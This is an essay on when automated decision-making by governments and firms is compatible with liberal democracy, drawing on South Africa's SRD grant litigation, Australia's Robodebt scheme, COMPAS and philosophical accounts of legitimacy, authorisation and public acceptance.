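# When automated decision-making is compatible with liberal democracy

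## Automated decisions and what liberal democracy asks of power

Automated decision-making is the use of software to make decisions about people, or to determine so much of a decision that an official has little left to decide. Public authorities use it to grant or refuse benefits, assess tax, process visas and advise judges on pre-trial detention. Banks, insurers, employers and online platforms use it to lend, set prices, screen job applicants and remove posts. The practice is older than modern artificial intelligence, and much of it still runs on ordinary programs that apply written rules. It raises a question political philosophers have long asked about ministers, judges and police, which is what gives anyone the right to exercise this power over other people, and on what terms. Liberal democracies set demanding terms because they regard citizens as free, equal and joint authors of the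 rules they live under.

### A refused claim

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant shows how such a decision works. The government introduced it in May 2020, during the covid pandemic, for adults who could not support themselves, and it now pays R370 a month (about US$23). *Flawed Sassa grant algorithms deepen inequality and violate constitutional rights* (Daily Maverick, 2026), an opinion article critical of the system, gives the hypothetical example of an unemployed applicant whose aunt has just died. Friends and relatives send money for the funeral to the applicant's bank account. After the funeral, the applicant claims the grant, and the software refuses the claim because the account shows money coming in. *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (Twala, 2025), the High Court judgment on the scheme, describes most of the real system behind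 this example.

The applicant first fills in an online form, since regulations of April 2022 closed every other way of applying. The South African Social Security Agency (SASSA), which runs the grant, then checks the claim against information from the banks and government records on identity, tax, unemployment insurance and student aid. People could step in at this stage, and to some extent they do. SASSA's counsel told the appeal court that call centres and kiosks offer applicants human help, according to SABC News' *SASSA tells court measures are in place to improve SRD grant access* (2026). But helping someone complete a form does not involve judging the claim. An official could also check whether the records are current. The organisations that brought the case cited a 2021 university study which found that the unemployment data were more than a year old. The study put wrongful refusals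 at about 35%, an estimate based on the age of the data and the rate at which people move in and out of work, so the figure gives only a rough idea of the scale of the problem.

The program then applies the rule, under which an applicant qualifies with no more than R624 a month in "income" and "financial support". According to its opponents, SASSA read those words to cover any payment into the account, whatever it was for. If R3,000 arrived for the funeral, the program compares it with R624 and the claim fails. Under the April 2022 regulations, the bank's figure prevailed even when the government's own databases indicated otherwise. This program doesn't compute a score, but other systems turn dozens of facts into a single number, such as an estimated probability that a claim is fraudulent, and act on everyone above a cut-off. With either design, a caseworker could intervene at the threshold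 and ask the one question that matters about the R3,000, which is whose money it was.

The applicant then receives notice of the refusal. An official could read refusals before they go out, but SASSA regards case-by-case human work as unmanageable. At the appeal hearing of August 2026, its counsel said that some 15 million people were on the system and that requiring human intervention would bring "administrative paralysis", according to allAfrica's *Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant*. Treasury's lawyers had argued in the High Court that no other method proved individual means as reliably, and that a scheme of this size needed protection against fraud. These are serious points, and a slow system also leaves people without food.

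The appeal is the last chance for a person to correct a mistake, and it was the weakest part of the design. The regulations barred applicants from submitting new evidence, so the funeral bill could not help. The state conceded as much before Twala, who thought the process should become a complete rehearing. In the appeal court, the state nevertheless offered appeals as the remedy for out-of-date records. *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reported that the organisations opposing the state claimed that 99% of appeals failed. That rate could in principle mean that nearly all the refusals were correct, but it is also roughly what one would expect when appeals are decided on the same data as the original refusals.

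In January 2025, Twala found several of the regulations unconstitutional and held that one-off payments and gifts should not count as income. The government appealed. On 25 November 2026, Damons (2026) reported in *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* that the social development department was still waiting for the Supreme Court of Appeal's judgment.

### Rules, models and the people around them

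The refusal in this example is an automated decision, meaning a decision about a person that software makes or largely determines. It is also a fully automated decision, because no human judges the individual case before the decision takes effect. The possibility of an appeal does not change this, since the applicant has already gone without the money. The deployer is the authority or firm that uses the system to decide, in this case SASSA, and the decision subject is the applicant.

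SASSA's software, as the court record describes it, is rule-based, meaning that people wrote the rules and the program applies them. A learned model instead uses a decision method that its developers fitted to data. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of a textbook on fairness and machine learning, distinguishes two uses of learned models. One is to imitate past human judgements, as when a program learns to grade essays from teachers' marks. The other is to predict an outcome the deployer cares about, such as whether a borrower will repay, and base the decision on that prediction.

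The chapter gives good reasons to think that written rules, like learned models, can be dangerous. Programmers make mistakes when they turn a policy into code, and where the policy is vague they end up making policy themselves. Written rules also leave no room for facts that nobody foresaw. In one American system for allocating home care, an assessor recorded that an amputee had no foot problems.

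The type of software also doesn't determine how much people are involved in the decision. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions is testing a learned model on claims for Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reported that, according to the department, the model only helps choose which claims staff will review. So the British system learns from data and keeps an official in charge of the outcome, while the South African one applies a simple written rule with no official involved. But being selected for review already affects the claimant. Researchers at the Administrative Fairness Lab said that only 21% of reviews find a payment error, so most people reviewed had been paid correctly.

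"Human involvement" can therefore mean very different jobs. A human in the loop must judge the individual case before the decision takes effect, as the British official who examines a selected claim does. A monitor watches the system as a whole and can stop it. A SASSA manager who saw nearly every appeal fail would have had reason to suspend the bank check, but could not have learned about the funeral from the totals. Other people only set the system up. They choose the data, write the rule or train the model, and set the threshold, then have no further part in what happens to anyone.

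That last group may matter most. Between March and April 2022, the number of approved applicants fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million. The legal scholar Mark Gaffley, writing in allAfrica's *Governments Shouldn't Rely On AI to Decide Who Gets a Social Grant*, attributed the drop to the new digital process. But the same regulations also cut the income threshold from R595 to R350 (a later settlement raised it to R624), so it is unclear from these figures how much of the drop was due to automation and how much to the lower threshold. Either way, officials changed the result for millions of people without looking at any individual claim.

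### What liberal democracy demands

*Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (Lazar 2022) defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes without their being able to do the same to you. SASSA has this kind of power over applicants. Software increases that power and concentrates it in fewer hands, because the program applies one reading of the word "income" to every claim in the country. A clerk with an unusual view of whether funeral money counts as income would have affected only the claims that clerk handled.

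Liberal democrats accept that somebody has to decide who gets the grant, but they think such power needs justifying because it conflicts with things they value. On Lazar's account, individual liberty is protection from wrongful interference and from the risk of it, and anyone with power over you exposes you to that risk. (Republican philosophers go further and object to the mere possibility of interference.) Wrongly refusing somebody the R370 grant arguably interferes with their liberty, because South Africa's constitution gives people who cannot support themselves a right of access to social assistance, so the refusal withholds something they already have a claim to.

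Power also threatens equal standing, which Lazar calls relational equality. People have it when they recognise one another as moral equals and their institutions reflect that equality. If one side decides and the other can only receive the decision, the relationship is a hierarchy. When a few people hold such power over everyone else, the society does not govern itself collectively, because those few set the terms the others live under.

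The rule of law makes a more procedural demand. Those in power must follow clear rules that the public knows in advance, apply them consistently, and let a person who faces an adverse decision see the evidence and respond to it. Power that its holder can use at whim fails this test. Software is rather good at consistency, which is one argument in its favour. But the textbook chapter, drawing on work by Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman on arbitrariness in algorithmic decisions, points out that a decision can also be arbitrary because there is no good reason for the rule itself. A coach who always picks runners by the colour of their shoes is consistent but still arbitrary. Treating burial money as wages looks like the same sort of mistake.

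These tensions ease when power has limits and when the people subject to it have authorised it. Limits reduce the risk of wrongful interference and give the governed some control over those who govern them. Authorisation changes the relationship more deeply, because the people subject to an official's power have granted it and can take it back. Power is legitimate, meaning rightfully held and exercised over others, when it meets the proper terms. Rubel, Castro and Pham survey rival theories of those terms in *Democratic Obligations and Technological Threats to Legitimacy*.

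### Public and private power

This reasoning applies whether or not the decision-maker is a government. Lazar argues that power over others always needs justification, but that the justification is sometimes very easy. If you love someone who does not love you back, that person has considerable power over you but owes you no hearing or vote. The demands of justification grow with the stakes, and also when the powerful party governs, meaning that it sets and enforces an institution's norms.

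Credit, work and access to a large platform can meet that description. A refused loan may determine where a family lives, and a rejected job application may determine whether it has an income. The usual objection is that private firms face competition, so a person refused by one lender can try another, whereas there is only one SASSA. This objection has some force, and it helps to explain why the law often requires governments to have a rational basis for their decisions while leaving companies free to decide badly. Yet few people would accept an employer who chose staff by tossing a coin, even if applicants could try other employers. The objection also assumes that lenders decide differently from one another. If ten lenders buy the same scoring program, an applicant rejected by one will probably be rejected by all of them.

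Platforms are a slightly different case. Removing or demoting one post usually matters little to its author, but the rule behind the decision applies to everyone's posts at once and can affect what a whole country argues about.

Most automated decisions in private life are far from governing anyone. When a shop's program withholds a discount code or a streaming service recommends the wrong film, the customer loses little and can go elsewhere. The boundary is a matter of degree, and a firm can cross it simply by growing. Even when the stakes are high, a private firm cannot trace its power to an election as a ministry can. Citizens authorise a bank, for example, at most indirectly, through the laws that license and restrain it.

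Where the stakes are high enough, four conditions are candidates for making an automated decision rightful:

- democratic authorisation, a grant of power traceable to a decision in which citizens have equal influence, directly or through representatives;
- an explanation of how the system decides, good enough for people to judge whether it governs them rightfully;
- a mandatory third-party audit, in which a body independent of both developer and deployer examines the system against stated criteria;
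- an appeal to someone able to change the decision, together with the continuing power of legislatures, courts and the public to inspect, alter or end the system.

A system could meet all four and still employ a caseworker to judge each claim, so meeting them does not settle whether it could rightly do without one. The familiar argument for removing the human is that the machine decides as well as a person or better. SASSA argued more modestly that nobody could process its 15 million files by hand. A liberal democracy would need to accept that a decision made without a human is at least as legitimate as a caseworker's, and neither argument establishes this.

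## Legitimacy, accuracy and public acceptance

If SASSA rewrote its program to recognise funeral money and refuse nobody who qualified for the grant, applicants would have much less to complain about. They could still ask what entitled SASSA, or whoever wrote the new program, to decide which payments count as income. A lower error rate would not settle that question. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) argue in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* that writers on automated decisions often miss it because they confuse legitimacy with accuracy, fairness, efficiency or public support.

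Stone and Mittelstadt treat legitimacy, the rightfulness of power, as a relation between those who decide and those subject to the decision. A single system can create several such relations. Some American courts use COMPAS, a program that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend, when they decide whom to detain before trial. The judge's power over the defendant comes from the state, but the judge's appointment does not explain why Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, should also influence the decision. Stone and Mittelstadt do not think every new program needs a new grant of power. An insurer that may lawfully set premiums can use software to set them, unless the software substantially changes what the insurer can do or gives someone new a share in the decision.

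### What, how and who

Lazar asks three questions about any power: what its holder uses it for, how they exercise it, and who has the right to exercise it. For the South African grant, the "what" question is fairly easy, since few people object to relieving poverty or to keeping the money from those who don't need it. The scheme did badly on the "how" question, because its records were stale and its appeals admitted no new evidence. The "who" question is whether the people who decided what counted as "income" had the right to decide it.

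A good answer to one of these questions does not answer the others. Stone and Mittelstadt's example is the law against murder in apartheid South Africa. The regime had no right to govern, but it was better for it to enforce this law than to let people kill each other. The good end made the enforcement permissible but did not make the regime legitimate. Lazar speaks of a "moral residue" in such cases, a complaint that remains even when the act was justified on balance. Conversely, a government with every right to run a grant scheme can run it disgracefully.

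The two works use "legitimacy" differently. Lazar uses it for how power is exercised, so power is legitimate when its holder stays within the proper limits and procedures. He calls the right to hold power "authority". Stone and Mittelstadt use "legitimacy" for who may hold power. The disagreement is mostly verbal, since both works require a rightful holder and proper conduct, but it can mislead. An agency that calls its system legitimate may mean only that it follows published rules, while the public may think it is claiming that it was entitled to make them. To be legitimate in the broader sense, the agency must have the right to its power and also exercise it properly.

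Accuracy, fairness and efficiency all belong under "how", since they describe whether decisions match the facts, whether the procedure and its results are equitable, and how much time and money the work takes. SASSA's argument from the size of its caseload is about efficiency. Accuracy can be judged only after somebody decides what the correct answer is. The original program may have been accurate at finding accounts that received more than R624. It went wrong only if the aim was to find people who could support themselves, and no test of the software could have established that this was the aim. Gill-Pedro (2025), in *Machine Discretion and Democratic Practice*, argues that discretion in a democracy is a political matter, and the question of what counts as "income" seems to support him. He observes that replacing human discretion with machine discretion seems sensible if discretion is a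 technical matter of producing accurate and unbiased decisions.

It is less clear whether expertise helps make an agency's power legitimate. The legal scholars Ryan Calo and Danielle Citron have argued that agencies are given power partly because they know their field, and that they weaken their claim to it when they adopt software their own staff don't understand. Stone and Mittelstadt reply that expertise affects how well an agency decides and whether it pursues the right goals, and so cannot make its power legitimate. This seems a little too strong, since a parliament often chooses an agency over other bodies because of what its staff know. Still, the agency has its power because parliament chose it, and a consultancy with equally knowledgeable staff has no power to refuse anyone a grant.

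### Whether competence gives a right to decide

Stone and Mittelstadt test the idea that competence confers power with the example of a friend who spends on impulse and likes risky investments. You have an excellent record as an investor, care about your friend, and would make every decision by a proper procedure. You would manage your friend's money better, but you still have no right to take it over. Similarly, being good at picking the fastest supermarket queue does not entitle you to choose where other people stand.

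The verdict is surely right, but it is persuasive partly because the money is the friend's own, so nobody else needs to manage it. Applicants for a public grant can't approve their own claims, and once somebody else has to decide, competence looks much more relevant. A better test is another case that Stone and Mittelstadt mention in passing, in which a defendant's bail is set by Magistrate Smith rather than by Joe, a member of the public. Even if Joe is a better judge of defendants than Smith, he has no authority to set bail. So competence is not enough even where somebody must decide, although it may be an excellent reason to appoint Joe when Smith retires.

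Instrumentalists about legitimacy think this gives results too small a role. Arneson (2003), in *Defending the Purely Instrumental Account of Democratic Legitimacy*, accepts with qualifications that a legitimate government today must be democratic, but he holds that democracy is legitimate only because it has better consequences for people over time than any feasible alternative. *An argument against a basic right to democratic say*, a commentary on his work, states the underlying principle that any right giving someone significant power over other people's lives can only be justified instrumentally. The principle has some appeal, since a vote is a small share of power over strangers and it is reasonable to ask why anyone should have it unless it does people some good.

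Instrumentalism can also account for the cases of Joe and the friend. Arneson compares whole ways of governing over time, and a society in which anyone who felt wiser than the magistrate could take over the hearing would be miserable, because people overrate their own judgement and defendants wouldn't know whose orders to obey. The same goes for taking over other people's bank accounts. The examples therefore refute the crude view that the better decision-maker may always step in, but not Arneson's view.

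Separating the two sides requires a case where unauthorised rule really does produce better results in the long run. Lazar gives the example of a wise and benign dictator, whom he thinks people still have good reason to overthrow just because he is a dictator. An instrumentalist will deny this, and it is hard to see how the example could persuade anyone who doesn't already share the intuition. Lazar adds that illegitimate power is unlikely to be used wisely for long, but this is a point about consequences, so Arneson could accept it without conceding anything. Democrats also can't set competence aside by insisting that nobody should rule over anybody else, because, as the philosopher Estlund argues, accounts of this kind still need to answer the case for rule by the wise.

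A more promising objection is that people disagree about which results are good. One citizen cares most that no hungry person goes without the grant, and another that no money goes to fraud. The aim of "better consequences" doesn't determine how to weigh these concerns until somebody chooses a measure. The instrumentalist can say that there is a right answer whatever people believe. Rubel and colleagues describe the philosopher Fabienne Peter's response that legitimacy has to be able to settle political disagreement, at least for a time, and that moral facts can help only through people's beliefs about them. If nobody can identify the correct answer, its existence doesn't settle who should act on it. This doesn't defeat Arneson, who may reply that democracy is the best method anyone has found for dealing with such disagreement. But it does mean that a deployer cannot settle the matter by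 announcing that its results are better.

Instrumentalism supports the capability argument, the claim that a machine may replace a human if it decides as well or better, less than it may seem to. A trial in which a program makes fewer mistakes than caseworkers compares only decisions, while Arneson's standard compares arrangements over time, including how quickly anyone notices a bad rule and whether they can change it. The evidence is also often missing. Lazar points out that when a judge detains a defendant because of a risk score, no one can check what the defendant would have done if released. Those who reject instrumentalism, however, still have to give weight to results. Stone and Mittelstadt say at one point that we must simply accept inefficiency and inaccuracy in exchange for legitimate power, which is hard to say to someone who has gone hungry because of an authorised mistake. They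 then concede that this reply doesn't take the worry seriously enough, and look for ways to give experts a role within democratic limits.

### Consent, public reason and equal influence

If competence does not give a right to decide, that right must come from something else. Stone and Mittelstadt consider three possible sources from the philosophy of the state and think that different ones may suit different systems.

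Consent is an obvious basis for legitimacy, especially with private firms, since people form and change most private relationships by agreement. But consent counts only if people know what they are agreeing to and have a reasonable alternative. Many don't know that software is making decisions about them. Even if told, they may not understand a model with millions of interacting parts, and they would arguably also need to know about its training data and its role in the wider procedure. Better disclosure could fix some of these problems.

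Consent requires a reasonable alternative, which people subject to automated decisions often lack. A defendant can't choose a different court, a borrower can't avoid credit scoring if every lender uses it, and a school that admits pupils without an algorithm may be too far away. Since poor people have the fewest alternatives, Stone and Mittelstadt conclude that under a consent standard they would be the most exposed to illegitimate systems. The standard would also condemn acceptable systems, so it can't be defended on the ground that the systems it condemns deserve it. Someone who needs R370 for food has no reasonable alternative to a caseworker's decision either, so consent can't distinguish a bad program from a well-run welfare office. Consent remains useful where people can easily refuse, as with a shop's loyalty scheme.

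Public reason is a standard of legitimacy that does not require people's actual agreement. In John Rawls's version, power is legitimate when its holders exercise it under a constitution whose essentials no reasonable person would reject, and they must be able to defend those essentials with reasons that do not depend on any one religion or philosophy. Reuben Binns proposed in 2018 that such reasons could also govern automated decisions. They would give deployers and the people subject to the decisions common ground when they disagree, and would limit what a deployer may do.

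Requiring public reasons works quite well for ruling things out. No ministry could justify a program that refused the grant to members of one church. The requirement helps much less with the details, which largely make up the work of building a system. Public reasons don't determine whether the income threshold should be R595 or R624. Stone and Mittelstadt point out that Rawls confined the requirement to constitutional fundamentals and thought many, perhaps most, political questions fell outside it.

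Stone and Mittelstadt's main example is a program that predicts reoffending. Somebody must choose the score above which a defendant counts as dangerous. A lower cut-off means detaining more people who would not have reoffended, but releasing fewer who will. Reasonable citizens disagree about how to weigh the jobs lost and families broken by detention against harm to future victims. Stone and Mittelstadt say that the choice must then rest on private reasons, drawn from people's own moral or religious outlooks. It may be more accurate to say that both sides have good public reasons that don't settle the question, but either way the designer can't justify a cut-off by public reasons alone. Stone and Mittelstadt make an exception for systems so important that they have become part of society's basic structure, where public reasons are supposed to be more complete, but somebody would still have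 to choose the cut-off.

Democratic authorisation copes better with disagreement because it requires only that people have had equal influence over who decides and within what limits, not that they agree on the answer. A citizen who wanted a different cut-off then has no grounds to complain of being ruled by a superior, since her view counted for as much as anyone else's. She doesn't have to vote on the cut-off itself. Legislatures already regulate insurers without setting anyone's premium, and Stone and Mittelstadt think existing institutions could govern automated systems in much the same way.

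The weak point is equal influence, because an elected representative has far more say than a voter. *What Could Justify Representative Democracy* (2018) argues that equality gives good reasons to prefer elected rulers to oligarchs and hereditary monarchs, but that it is hard to justify on the same grounds letting officials rule largely as they see fit between elections. Wealth distorts influence further. Stone and Mittelstadt answer that voters should be able to choose policies as well as people, and to contest decisions afterwards. They add that authorisation confers legitimacy by degrees, so an imperfect democracy still confers some. This is plausible, but it leaves open how much authorisation is enough.

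Authorisation also cannot guarantee a decent result, as Stone and Mittelstadt admit. The government that defended the April 2022 grant regulations was elected, but the High Court still found several of them unconstitutional. Establishing who was entitled to decide did not settle how they should decide, and millions of applicants depended on how they did.

### Can acceptance make power rightful?

A deployer cannot avoid these difficulties just by showing that the public is content, because people can be wrong. The sociologist Max Weber held that systems of authority rest on the belief of those who obey, and many social scientists accordingly call an institution legitimate when people regard it as such. But Rubel and colleagues note that a population may accept a ruler because of his charisma, which has no bearing on whether his actions are justifiable. Enron and Volkswagen had excellent reputations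 until their misconduct came out.

Stone and Mittelstadt think people are especially likely to misjudge automated systems, because they stop questioning services they use every day, they tend to see software as objective, and companies keep much of the relevant information secret. Public acceptance is therefore sometimes poor evidence of legitimacy. Campaigners can still use it to put pressure on companies, as they did when they threatened the reputations of Nike and Apple over sweatshop labour.

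Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, gives belief a much larger role. He defines legitimacy as public acceptance, meaning a widespread belief among those subject to a power that its holders exercise it rightfully. He cites Stone and Mittelstadt in agreement that good performance is no substitute for authorisation, but he adopts the kind of definition they criticise. His best evidence is social media. The platforms gave people far more access to speech and to an audience, yet the public came to ask why a handful of firms should make the rules. The firms then risked losing users and facing tighter regulation. Abiri expects the same to happen to AI systems that work well, even to benevolent ones, and concludes that lawmakers should pursue public recognition as a separate goal alongside safety.

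Abiri offers three principles for doing so. Integration means making the rules in places the public already regards as authoritative, such as a legislature or an agency's formal rulemaking, or, for private firms, a code supervised by a regulator. Familiarity means presenting rules and reasons in forms people know how to use, such as a plain-language rulebook with stable terms and a public log of changes. Contestation means what he calls a credible second look, in which an impartial reviewer with access to the full record responds by a published deadline and can remedy errors, a standard SASSA's appeals would have fallen far short of.

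These are sensible principles, but Abiri's definition does not support them well. He cites a study by Fu, Xu and Zhang which found that legal form alone, without guaranteed rights or independent courts, raised the perceived legitimacy of government policies among respondents in China. This held even for controversial policies such as online censorship, although signs of fair treatment had a larger effect. If legitimacy is just recognition, then the censors gained some of it by putting their rules in legal form, a conclusion few liberal democrats would want to accept.

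Abiri warns against "legitimacy-washing", where an organisation displays policies and review boards that change little. Yet this warning needs some standard other than people's belief in the organisation's legitimacy. A sham appeal process that everyone trusts has full recognition, but it is still wrong because nobody can win. Abiri could answer that people eventually see through shams, which is often true, but that would make getting caught the fault. His comments on Meta's Oversight Board, the court-like body that reviews the company's content decisions, suggest a better answer. He says that the board's procedures may legitimate how Meta moderates posts, but cannot explain why Meta should hold such power in the first place. This is the "who" question again, and a survey showing that users are satisfied wouldn't settle it.

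Abiri presents his claim as a modest sociological one and does not argue that belief makes wrongful power rightful. As a sociological claim, it is strong, because power that people refuse to recognise provokes resistance, and a system nobody will obey cannot do much good. Belief may also matter in a more limited way to legitimacy proper. Rubel and colleagues report that the republican philosopher Philip Pettit proposes a "tough luck" test, under which authority is legitimate when people whose preferences lose out can regard that as mere bad luck. The test depends on what people can reasonably think given how they are governed, which a successful publicity campaign does not change.

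### Whether the standard depends on the decision

So far the same demands have applied to a bail decision and a R370 grant. Erman and Furendal, two political theorists at Stockholm University, argue that the requirements should vary with the context and complexity of the decision. They do so in almost identical abstracts, Erman's for *Automated Public Decision-Making and Democratic Legitimacy* and Furendal's for *Automated Decision-Making in the Public Sector*. Rule-based systems may suffice for routine, low-stakes decisions, such as processing standard applications, if they are transparent and accountable. Decisions that involve value judgements or have large social effects might need more public deliberation, and they argue that authorities can't hand these over entirely to learned models without losing democratic legitimacy.

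Some variation of this kind is hard to deny. A public consultation on software that renews library cards would make no sense. But a routine decision can have high stakes. The South African grant involves a standard form and a simple rule, applied millions of times, yet the stakes are very high for an applicant with no other income. The death of someone's aunt also showed that applying the rule could take more than arithmetic. Classifying a decision as routine involves a value judgement about which facts can matter, and an authority that wants to automate cheaply has an obvious motive to classify as many decisions as possible that way.

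Erman and Furendal also worry that a system that suits one country may be wrong for another. A few multinational companies are likely to build the systems for a world market, but each authority applies its own law to its own population, often with patchy data. A poor fit would undermine the savings and consistency that made automation attractive.

In the announcement of another talk, *Automated Decision-Making and the Problem of Democratic Legitimacy in the Relocation of Discretion*, Erman turns from the type of decision to who exercises discretion. Automation moves it from caseworkers to the people who design the system. Erman contrasts KROM, which the Swedish public sector developed itself, with Michigan's privatised MiDAS. She argues that democratic legitimacy can survive if the designers work inside a publicly accountable institution, even though decisions become more technical and centralised.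 When discretion passes to a private vendor, citizens find it harder to contest the rules, and the agency, its contractors and their technical intermediaries can blame one another when something goes wrong.

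## Democratic authorisation of an automated system

A parliament that creates a benefit usually decides who should get it and leaves an agency to run it. When the agency buys or builds software to do this, it makes many choices that affect who gets paid, and members of parliament may never hear about them. Democratic authorisation has little value unless it at least sets limits on those choices.

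### What the authorisation must cover

The most obvious choice that needs authorisation is whether to use an automated system at all. Some statutes expressly allow a computer to make a decision, but agencies often infer this permission from their general powers. Britain's data protection regulator has taken the view that a public body with a lawful power may also choose to exercise it by automated means. This view is reasonable when a program only does sums a clerk would have done, but much less so when it replaces the only person who could have asked about individual circumstances, such as money for a funeral.

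Somebody also has to turn the law into instructions, which may not match it. *The Automated Administrative State* (Calo and Citron, 2021) describes a Colorado benefits system that ran on more than 900 rules, none of which had gone through the public consultation that American agencies normally hold before making rules. The system ended the public health insurance of breast cancer patients because of income and asset limits that no federal or state law authorised. It also refused food stamps to people with past drug convictions, contrary to Colorado law, and made staff ask applicants whether they were beggars. Calo and Citron think such errors usually come from inattention rather than malice.

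A learned model needs an objective, the quantity its developers train it to predict or maximise. An agency that wants to "reduce fraud" might train a model to find as many false claims as possible, or to recover as much money as possible. The second model would flag fewer but larger cases than the first, so different people would come under suspicion. Since no model is perfect, someone must also decide how many honest people it may wrongly flag to catch the dishonest ones.

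An automated system may change after parliament approves it. South Africa's government changed its income threshold by regulation, where anyone could read the new figure. But if an agency retrains a machine-learning model on newer data, two applicants with identical facts can get different answers a month apart without any change in the law. No parliament could vote on every update, but it could require new approval when an agency changes the system's objective or when errors exceed a stated limit.

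### From caseworkers to designers and vendors

The Dutch public administration scholars Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis described in 2002 how computers change an agency. In what they called a street-level bureaucracy, officials meet applicants and judge their cases. In a screen-level bureaucracy, officials still handle the case, but a computer guides them through it. In a system-level bureaucracy, the software decides, and the most important staff are those who design and maintain it. They still exercise discretion, but they do so once and in advance for every applicant.

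A voter has no influence over which caseworker reads her file, and very little over what that caseworker thinks of people who claim benefits. A parliament could at least inspect a rule written in code and change it for everybody at once, provided someone in government understands the code.

In 2016 Arkansas stopped sending nurses to assess how much home care disabled residents needed, and hired a software company to automate the assessment. The system cut an amputee's care because he had no "foot problems". According to Calo and Citron, it harmed nearly half the recipients and left some severely disabled people alone for hours without food, a toilet or medicine. Officials admitted in court that they did not know how it worked. The algorithm's creators and the vendors could not or would not explain it either, and the agency and its partners conceded that they had missed errors which the people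 suing them had found. The legislature had given the agency power over home care, but it is hard to say that the agency was exercising that power.

COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, raises a similar problem even though a judge makes the final decision. A Wisconsin judge considered Eric Loomis's COMPAS score before sentencing him to prison. Loomis objected that Northpointe, the program's developer, kept its method of weighing the factors secret. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected his challenge, holding that judges could consider the score as long as it did not determine the sentence. The court also required written warnings about the tool's limitations.

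That ruling deals with how judges use the score, but it does not explain why a company should choose which facts count towards the score and how heavily. A judge who doesn't know the weights cannot correct them, so Northpointe keeps most of its influence despite the warnings. A state could authorise that influence by publishing the weights and adopting them as its own policy, so that voters would at least know who is responsible for them.

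### Who may choose the threshold

The hardest choice to authorise is the trade-off between errors, because it looks like a technical setting. Suppose an agency receives 10,000 claims, of which 200 are fraudulent. A model scores each claim, and the agency flags those above a cut-off. With a high cut-off, it catches 80% of the frauds and flags 5% of the 9,800 honest claimants. With a low cut-off, it catches 90% of the frauds but flags 10% of the honest claimants.

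| Policy | Frauds found | Honest people flagged | Claims classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nobody | 0 | 0 | 98% |
| High cut-off | 160 | 490 | 94.7% |
| Low cut-off | 180 | 980 | 90% |

The low cut-off catches 20 more frauds than the high one, but it also flags 490 more honest people, or 24.5 for each extra fraud. That is about eight times the rate at the high cut-off, which flags about three honest people for each of the 160 frauds it catches. Anyone who prefers the low cut-off must therefore think that catching one more fraud justifies at least 24.5 wrongful flags.

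Statistics cannot determine which of these people is right. Choosing the most accurate policy would be absurd, since an agency that flags nobody classifies 98% of claims correctly but finds no fraud. The answer also depends on what a flag does. Sending 490 more letters asking for a payslip may be a tolerable nuisance, but if a flag stops the payment, 490 more honest households go without money they may need for food.

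The data scientist who built the model can estimate the 80% and the 5%, but she has no special standing to decide this. The vendor's claim is even weaker, and it may want a high number of detected frauds to show to the next customer. The agency has a better claim because parliament gave it the scheme to run, but it also has a budget to protect. Parliament has the strongest claim, but it can't know the error rates before anyone has built the system.

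A sensible division of responsibility would have parliament decide what may follow from a flag and cap the share of honest claimants the agency may flag, while the agency chooses the most effective cut-off within that cap. With a cap of 5%, the agency would have to go back to parliament and argue for the low cut-off before adopting it. The cap would need some monitoring, because the agency can learn how many honest people it flags only by investigating them, and how much fraud it misses only by checking a random sample of unflagged claims.

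The American legal scholar Coglianese (2023), in *Law and Empathy in the Automated State*, thinks automation may encourage this sort of precision. American courts require Congress to provide an "intelligible principle" when it delegates power to an agency, but that principle can be quite vague. Someone must specify a learned model's goal mathematically, so Coglianese expects pressure for clearer statutes. This could happen, but Colorado suggests that the statute may instead stay vague while a programmer fills in the details.

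### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme had the backing of an elected government and used a very simple rule, but the rule had no basis in law. Since 2004 a computer had compared the earnings people reported to the welfare agency with tax office records. It found about 300,000 discrepancies a year, and staff investigated the 20,000 or so that looked most serious. The government wanted to pursue many more through Robodebt, which it promoted as a way to recover A$1.7 billion, according to The Independent's *Australia agrees record payout for victims of illegal Robodebt scheme*.

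Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from about July 2015 to November 2019. According to the Federal Court judge Beach (2026) in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, the system took a person's income figure from the tax office, averaged it over a period to get an assumed fortnightly income, and compared this with the income the person had reported. If the figures differed, the person had to explain why, and anyone who did not became a debtor. The government then recovered the money from later benefits, tax refunds or bank accounts.

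Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then loses her job and spends the other half on a benefit, correctly reporting zero earnings each fortnight. The tax office has her yearly total of A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 over 26 fortnights. The program therefore counts A$1,000 of earnings in each fortnight for which she reported none. If the benefit fell by 50 cents for each dollar earned (a simplified rule, for illustration), the program would calculate an overpayment of A$500 a fortnight, or A$6,500 in all, although she owes nothing.

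The tax record in this example is accurate and the division is correct. Someone who earned A$1,000 every fortnight and hid it would have the same yearly total. So the total gave the agency a reason to ask her about her income, but it couldn't prove a debt. Under Robodebt, the agency treated a failure to answer as proof. Some of the debts dated from before the period for which the tax office tells people to keep records, which made answering even harder.

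The government eventually admitted that it had no proper legal basis for debts that rested only on averaging. Beach found that this was certainly clear by 2017, and perhaps by March 2015. The administrative tribunal that heard individual appeals repeatedly rejected averaging, and the government also had legal advice against it. But a tribunal ruling helped only the person who appealed, so the department could lose one case while it sent the same calculation to thousands of others. A lawyer from the Department of Social Services later agreed, under questioning, that when draft legal advice was unfavourable, the department left it in draft.

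The government stopped treating averaging as sufficient proof of a debt in November 2019, when it conceded a test case in the Federal Court. By then it had unlawfully asserted at least A$1.763 billion in debts against about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them.

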